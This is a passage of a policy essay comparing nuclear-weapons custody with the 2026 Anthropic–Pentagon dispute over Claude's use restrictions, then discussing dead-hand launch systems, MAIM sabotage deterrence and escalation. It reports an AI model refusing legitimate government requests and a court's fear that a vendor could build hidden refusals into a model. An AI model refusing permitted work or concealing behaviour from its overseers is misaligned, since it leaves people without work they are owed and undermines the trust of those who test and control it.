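The general who gives an order, the officer with the second key and the analyst who reviews a target all work for the government, but the company that trained their software is private. American nuclear law largely avoided this problem by giving the government ownership of the weapons, the plants and the material inside them.

### Who owned the bomb

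President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it ownership of the country's fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and of the plants that produced it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about how to make one was secret from the moment it existed, even if the person who worked it out had never worked for the government. The commission could build bombs only with the president's consent, renewed every year.

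Companies still did much of the work, but they ran government property under contract and could leave. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for a wartime fee of one dollar, then asked to be released. General Electric took over in 1946, and the government kept the plant, the plutonium and the designs.

The commission also held the finished bombs. In July 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer them to the armed forces. Truman refused. According to Forrestal's diary, he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Truman first gave complete bombs to the Air Force in April 1951, during the Korean War, and President Eisenhower later transferred many more. Civilian custody became less practical once designers moved to sealed warheads. In 1967 President Johnson gave the military custody of all finished weapons.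 By then coded locks provided some of the control that civilian custody had provided.

### What the AI company keeps

Congress could pass such a law in 1946 because the government had paid for the bomb and already owned nearly everything involved. Private companies built today's frontier AI models, the most capable available. They own the weights, sell the public much the same models they sell the military, and replace those models every few months.

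Even when a private company makes the system, the government can have its own copy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. Once Anthropic had delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The delivered copy did not change by itself. Updating it meant installing a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested first. Anthropic's limits on use were promises in a contract that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

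### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

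On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by ordering that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in emails that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for the two excluded uses. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the military to use and essential to it.

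Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that order to contractors. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

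No deal followed, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to agreements made in May with eight AI companies for work on classified networks.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
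|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Late March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a refused contract term |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, the Pentagon's fear was reasonable |
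| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the evidence of danger weak. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government could not show that the company was able to do so. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The government's remaining reason was distrust of the company, which Michael had linked partly to Anthropic's statements in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

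The majority in Washington read the same events differently. According to the opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept offering it work, acting only when the company rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

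Katsas fears what a company might build into a model before delivery, and that risk remains even though the company cannot alter the model afterwards. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and chooses when to install it. Testing works well against ordinary faults but less well against behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. However, a dishonest supplier that signed every term would pose the same danger, so the fear justifies stricter checks on all models and gives little reason to single out Anthropic.

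For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other agencies may still use it, as may contractors in their other work, as MeriTalk reported after the first two rulings in April. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary to define key terms, even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

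### Why elected officials should decide

Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but they have no vote on who runs Anthropic. Truman's objection to the lieutenant colonel also applies to companies, because making or holding a weapon doesn't give anyone the right to decide how the country fights. Sandia's engineers, for example, could warn that a warhead was unsafe but had no say over its targets.

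Limits set by private companies are also hard to plan around. If a force used five models with five lists of forbidden tasks, its officers would have to know during a battle which software allowed which mission. The lists could also grow. A government lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company with humane limits could later change them under new owners, or to avoid offending a large customer abroad.

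Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. No commander could accept that during a missile attack. Amodei, however, wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael also cited an executive who had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, but the company did nothing to stop the operation and later confirmed that it had no objection. Even so, the principle does not depend on one company's conduct, because the next supplier might actually want a veto.

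A company's limits can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but in a war there may be no time to do that.

### Why the maker may decline

A company that has trained a model and watched it fail knows things about it that a buyer does not. In a 15 January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Aircraft manufacturers publish maximum loads for the same kind of reason, and this is not generally seen as giving them a veto over the air force.

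Declining to sell also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as it did when DuPont left Hanford. In her March ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that accepts its terms. Anthropic objected to the punishment that followed. In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the appeals court's decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If a supplier can lose billions of dollars for being honest about a weakness, the next one may keep quiet and leave the Pentagon to discover the weakness in combat.

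"Any lawful use" is also an open-ended promise, because a president can change policy without Congress. A supplier that signed in January might have relied on the 2024 list of forbidden uses, which disappeared five months later.

Anthropic's limit on choosing targets has better support than its limit on surveillance, though. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets is a technical question, and the answer could change as each new model is tested. The surveillance limit was also partly technical, because the company thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But its broader argument was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may be true, and a company is entitled to refuse work it thinks is wrong. Still, its engineers have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have, and Congress should decide that.

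A maker's knowledge of its model is incomplete even on reliability. Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon used its model. Other companies' willingness to sign is not evidence that their models are safer, because they also wanted the contracts.

The two positions conflict less if the maker's control ends at delivery. Until then, the maker could state in writing which uses its tests do not support and decline to supply the model for them. It should have no power to interfere afterward. If officials wanted to use the model beyond those limits, they could ask the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to test it for the new use, and a named official would sign for the result. If no supplier will sell on these terms, the government can train its own model or do without.

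### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

The President's June memorandum adopted the second half of that arrangement. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. The text refers to the capability to do these things, so a supplier's promise not to use a remote off switch would not be enough, and the system should not have one.

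This is a sound rule. Like the coded locks, it does not rely on anyone's good intentions, and it would stop a supplier from replacing a tested model with an untested one overnight. But a company that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot repair it until officials approve the change, so the government needs a fast way to approve urgent repairs.

It is unclear whether the clause covers refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery. Such a model could "prevent use" of itself for some task even if nobody interfered with it after delivery. If the clause covers trained refusals, it could also cover useful ones, such as refusing an order without a valid signature. Requiring suppliers to disclose every refusal they have deliberately trained, and officials to approve the list, would keep the useful refusals and reveal the others.

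A second clause tells officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. Officials may terminate a contract "for default", meaning the company broke it, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. They can grant waivers of up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security, but the agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

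*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises AI suppliers to watch for contract requirements based on the memorandum. Those contracts will have to define what counts as a pattern. Secretly changing a model twice surely would count, but declining twice to sell a model for a particular use should not, because the policies concern systems that the forces already depend on. An official who wanted to punish a difficult supplier could still interpret the wording more broadly.

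### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The government was now treating Anthropic as both a partner in AI safety and a risk to the military's supply chain.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the signatories called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summed up its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

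The White House added dates on 3 December, when it said the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must choose their auditors. Still, an outside auditor with real access could catch a careless training process that the Pentagon's testers would never see. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

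A separate federal review of frontier models, set up under an executive order of 2 June, gives the government priority access to them. The review is also voluntary and confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the review's terms. Early access lets officials examine a model before they buy it but does not settle who controls the copy they later put into service.

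| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI under NSPM-11 | AI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the design | Government | Usually the company | Company |
| Holder of the item in service | Armed forces | Government or its cloud provider | Not covered |
| Who may change it | Government only | Company, with federal approval | Company |
| Who checks it | Two departments | Government testers | Company staff and a hired auditor |
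| Penalty for a breach | Prison, for serious offences | Loss of contracts | None in law |

### What custody could mean for software

The Accord's reported commitments cover how companies run themselves, so they are not custody rules. NSPM-11 comes closer because it limits who may change a system in service. But its public text does not name a custodian for the approved copy or require anyone to check that the copy is still the approved one.

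Both gaps would be easy to close. A computer can calculate a fingerprint of a model, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one parameter. A government office could record the fingerprint of each version that passes testing, and the military could set its computers to run only those versions. Two certified people from different offices would have to approve each new entry, as under the two-person rule for warheads. The office would also need the authority to withdraw a version after a serious failure. If a cloud company runs the model, its staff would have to follow the same rules, because in practice they hold the weapon's software.

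The Atomic Energy Commission could also be confident that nobody else in the country had a bomb. An AI custodian could not have that confidence, because the company keeps the original model, may sell closely related models to millions of customers, and can have a copy stolen. Custody of software can protect the armed forces' copy but cannot prevent others from having the capability.

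## Deterrence and automated threats

Nuclear doctrine governs a state's own forces through locks, reviews and custody rules, and it also tries to influence rivals, mainly through deterrence. AI could upset deterrence by revealing where a country hides its weapons, or by taking over a launch decision that a sane leader would refuse to make. Governments may also threaten one another over AI development.

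### When a threat works

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker afterwards, as when a country promises to bomb an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, as when a country mines its own beaches.

A threat of punishment deters an attack when the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the harm it would do to the attacker, exceeds the attacker's expected gain. If an attacker values seizing an island at 10 and would lose 1,000 from retaliation, even a 2% chance of retaliation should deter the attack, because the expected loss is 20. The attacker acts on its own estimate, so a defender who intends to retaliate may still be attacked if the attacker thinks the threat is a bluff.

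An attacker may also hope to escape punishment by destroying the other side's weapons first. A second strike is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and states protect it by putting missiles in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for V*, the smallest gain that would justify a first strike:

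V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the loss the attacker takes from attacking in either case. If I is small enough to ignore, the threshold depends only on π and D.

| Chance that a first strike destroys every weapon | Gain needed to justify the strike |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the damage from retaliation |
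| 50% | Equal to the damage |
| 90% | One-ninth of the damage |
| 99% | One ninety-ninth of the damage |

In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy that became known as massive retaliation, under which the United States might answer even a conventional attack with a huge nuclear one. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, the threat became hard to believe. President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted that Washington would trade New York for Paris. The Kennedy administration therefore developed flexible response, which NATO adopted in 1967. It gave leaders conventional and limited nuclear options as well as a huge nuclear attack.

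By the late 1960s, both superpowers could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, a situation known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD gives both sides a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, but it also makes nuclear threats over smaller matters less believable, because carrying one out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state could instead threaten to raise the risk of a war that nobody chose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Schelling's example of two climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can step closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both.

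### Finding hidden weapons

MAD depends on neither side being able to find all of the other's weapons, and AI is good at searching. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while software combined their pictures with other intelligence almost immediately. At sea, sensors at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could warn of passing missile submarines. The US Office of Naval Research has run Task Force Ocean, a project that aimed to collect ocean data and train software to track better than people can.

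Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is about 35%, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. Britain normally has one such submarine on patrol, so an enemy with the same technology would have a 90% chance of sinking its whole force at sea. A large fleet would lose much of its advantage if one new kind of sensor worked against every submarine.

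AI can also help hide weapons. The Modern War Institute expects underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature and fake images inserted into an enemy's satellite data. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could keep forces hidden, and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

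Fearon's argument is more reassuring about attackers than about defenders. An attacker with a 90% chance of success would still have a 10% chance of losing its own cities, so few leaders would try. But a defender needs much less evidence to become nervous. If generals suspect that an enemy can see their submarines, they may want to fire early in a crisis, before they lose the missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could have this effect. AI may therefore make nuclear crises more dangerous well before it makes a disarming strike possible.

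Such fears also affect how much control a government gives to machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are more confident in their second strike. If so, the states most tempted to automate retaliation would be those with small or exposed arsenals, which are also likely to have the least money for testing it.

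### Perimeter and the American proposal

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they responded with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked once someone had switched it on. If radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic, because a person still had to decide whether to launch.

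Experts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts say the system would first try to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire special rockets that broadcast the order to launch. That version gives one official in a bunker less opportunity to refuse. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, but outsiders do not know in what form.

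Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could not deter adversaries who did not know it existed. It could still have made war less likely by reassuring Soviet leaders. If they trusted that someone would retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch at the first ambiguous warning. This is the best argument for a dead hand, but it applies only to a system that waits for actual nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a radar signal.

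In 2019 the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own dead hand. They have since repeated the proposal, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). The case for it is that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave leaders too little time to respond. An enemy might therefore hope to kill the president and cut communications before anyone could order retaliation.

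The proposal identifies a real weakness in command, but the United States has other ways to deal with it. Its submarines do not have to fire within minutes, command aircraft can take over from ground command centres, and Eisenhower prepared for the loss of the president by predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons. A machine would help only if everyone with that authority were dead or cut off while the weapons survived. The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that such use was "taking a back seat" to AI in planning, intelligence and office work.

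North Korea has made the most explicit public statement, declaring in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This could equally describe software or standing orders to officers. The difference may not matter much for deterrence, because an enemy planning to kill the country's leader has to take both possibilities seriously.

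### An experiment on automated threats

Perimeter was a means of retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use a similar system for aggression, invading a neighbour and putting a computer in charge of punishing anyone who came to help. Such a threat ought to be more believable than a human one because the computer would carry it out even if doing so were suicidal. The leader would have given up the ability to back down, like the driver in Schelling's game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

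Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament (MPs) and members of the public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning network detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

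| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it make people readier to back down? | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
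| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human one. But between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin, depending on the version, so automation made the threat stronger but not decisive. The second study used milder wording, leaving out a sentence that said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This may explain why automation had a weaker effect on willingness to back down in that study.

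The MPs' answers are harder to interpret, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that because nobody can bargain with a machine, MPs were less sure of their estimates for it and preferred to avoid the worst case. MPs may also have thought that voters would forgive them for retreating from something so new. Reading the two versions side by side may also have encouraged them to give different answers. The result is a reason for concern, but with only 117 participants it is weak evidence about what a British government would do.

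Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would probably lack this confirmation. Russia would have to prove that the system was on, and a computer with a secret off switch looks the same from outside as one without. A leader who wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep such a switch, and NATO would know it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an automated threat in nearly ideal conditions for the state making it.

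Making threats may harm a state later. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the research, also compares automated threats with vague ones that do not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found that, compared with the vague threat, the automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. But an explicit nuclear threat under human control had much the same effect, so a leader who had already decided to make one would lose little more by automating it.

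### The price of an accident

Suppose an automated launch system has a 0.1% chance each year of firing by mistake. The chance of at least one false launch over 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If five states each had such a system, the chance would be about 14%. Both figures are far above the one-in-a-billion limit for accidental detonation of a warhead in normal conditions.

The 0.1% figure is only an assumption, but it shows how much deterrence a dead hand would have to provide. A false launch would probably bring nuclear retaliation, so it would be about as bad for the country that launched by mistake as a deliberate attack on it. The system is worth having only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A country whose existing forces have already brought that chance down to 0.1% would get no net benefit even if the system deterred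 every remaining attack.

The risk also depends heavily on what sets off the launch. Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. The machine in the experiment needed only a report that NATO had launched a missile or deployed strike aircraft, and a training flight might look like such a deployment. Training AI to recognise an attack is also difficult, because developers have no data from real nuclear wars. Automated systems can also do their damage before anyone intervenes, and a missile cannot be recalled after launch. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, although the market recovered.

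A state that wants to frighten its rivals may see the risk of an accident as partly useful. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a target who fears an accident has another reason to back down. A government using automation for coercion might therefore tolerate a failure rate that a government using it for retaliation would reject. This is a good argument for banning automated launch altogether instead of setting a safety standard for it. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

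### Deterring the development of AI

A state can also try to deter AI development itself. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any state's attempt to gain such control. They might begin by secretly spoiling a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

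MAIM's name recalls MAD, but MAD deters by threatening punishment after an attack, while MAIM mainly threatens denial, by disabling the AI before its owner can use it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why a rival might not wait to retaliate. In its model, the first state to build human-level AI that obeys it dominates in every field, so the loser has no second strike. Waiting therefore protects neither side in this race, although it keeps both alive in a nuclear standoff.

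MAIM can work only if rivals can see a dangerous project, can sabotage it, agree on what would justify sabotage, and can keep the response limited. Critics have challenged all four premises.

### Seeing a dangerous project

Advanced AI is hard to hide completely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is also poor, so a capable state can probably steal information about their work.

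The size of a data centre is a poor guide to how capable the software inside it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Better algorithms had reduced the computing power the model needed, so a spy who counted chips would have underestimated it. Conversely, if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might think it was racing to superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project.

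Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also want rivals to agree on inspections and other forms of transparency. Their reply is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the problem, but it does not show that MAIM would solve it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting superintelligence development, finds the argument circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they cannot make a precise threat until they learn from inspections what the other side is doing.

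### Stopping the project

Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy of the model and rebuild a damaged data centre. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

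A delay may still be useful. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in early 2025. Delaying American work by six months would have erased that lead. But the United States could have delayed China in the same way, and the race would have continued more slowly.

A threat of delay is also a weak deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. If both choices end with no superintelligence, the state might as well try. Suppose winning is worth 100 times what the project costs. A government that considers only those two amounts should keep going unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than 99% of the time. If sabotage works only half the time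 and a winner would escape punishment, rivals would have to threaten a state whose project was sabotaged with further damage almost as great as the value of winning, so MAIM would depend on punishment after all.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined rival. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and it would learn from small early attacks that worse ones may follow. This is plausible for a cautious government. However, the same spending makes later sabotage less likely to work, so a state that threatens sabotage to slow a rival down could lose its best chance to carry it out.

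### Agreeing on a red line

MAIM's proponents propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Some critics think it could take only days or weeks.

The line is also hard to locate because companies approach it gradually. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think the early stages may already be visible in AI agents' crucial role in AI engineering. If machines do 60% of the work this year and 80% next year, no particular day justifies an attack. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor makes a series of small gains, none of which gives the other side a clear reason to fight. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing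 power. Outsiders could monitor those more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without ever saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But a national blackout is a sudden event that both sides would recognise. Automated research happens out of sight and grows gradually, so the closer precedents are the theft of secrets and quiet intrusion into networks, which vague American threats did little to prevent.

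### Keeping the response limited

The MAIM plan includes an escalation ladder in which states would begin with minor sabotage, leaving time to talk. It also proposes that states build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The target may not accept that an attack is minor. Wildeford and Delaney note that under the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review the United States might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war and do nothing, in which case MAIM would fail. Or it might attack and misjudge the American reaction. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects more broadly that MAIM would make preventive war a permanent policy. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's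 homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is both hard to believe and dangerous to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They argue that frightened states would attack anyway, and that agreed steps are better than improvised ones. They expect that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging the leading models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes the race itself, also treats preventive war as a serious risk, especially if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

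MAIM's effect on the risk of war therefore depends on what states would do without it. If they would attack anyway, rules for limited sabotage could save lives. Mazarr sees little sign so far that they would, since American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden, decisive defeat. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage might create the fear it was meant to manage.

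### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing so that it never fell far behind, watch the other closely, and protect its own data centres, power supplies and networks well enough to survive an attack and retaliate. Mazarr argues that this is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when each side's ability to retaliate made a first strike pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, similarly recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

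These plans assume that no country will suddenly gain an overwhelming lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If that is wrong, a resilient country could still lose to a rival with far better AI. MAIM gives that possibility more weight, but if the theory is wrong, a state might start a war over an ordinary data centre. Resilience is the better starting point because most resilience measures, such as stronger cybersecurity and spare power supplies, would be useful under either theory and threaten nobody.

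Even if this argument remains unsettled, a military doctrine can forbid any program to start an act of sabotage by itself, though AI may help analysts judge how far a rival's project has advanced. AI Frontiers mentions the possibility that a state could set its sabotage plans to activate automatically. Such a system would be a dead hand with a much less reliable trigger than Perimeter's, since it would respond to an estimate of a rival's progress instead of a nuclear explosion. The president should decide whether to order sabotage, because the target might treat even a cyberattack on its leading data centres as the start of a war.

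## Escalation control

States use deterrence to prevent war and escalation control to keep a crisis or small war from growing into a larger one. AI affects escalation control because autonomous weapons can respond to one another within seconds and officers may ask language models what to do next.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It is deliberate when a government intends it, as when President Nixon mined North Vietnam's main harbour in May 1972. It is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but does not realise that its rival will see the act as escalation. In late 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, and China entered the war in strength, which their commander had not expected. Escalation is accidental when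 nobody intended the act itself. German bombers hit central London in August 1940, apparently by mistake, and Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night.

Deterrence is the main remedy for deliberate escalation, and locks, testing and discipline are the main remedies for accidents. Neither helps much with inadvertent escalation, because the forces are doing what their government wanted. To prevent it, the government needs to know what its rival would regard as a provocation. That is harder to judge with autonomous weapons, because programmers and officers choose a drone's responses months before the crisis.

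### Ladders, chance and firebreaks

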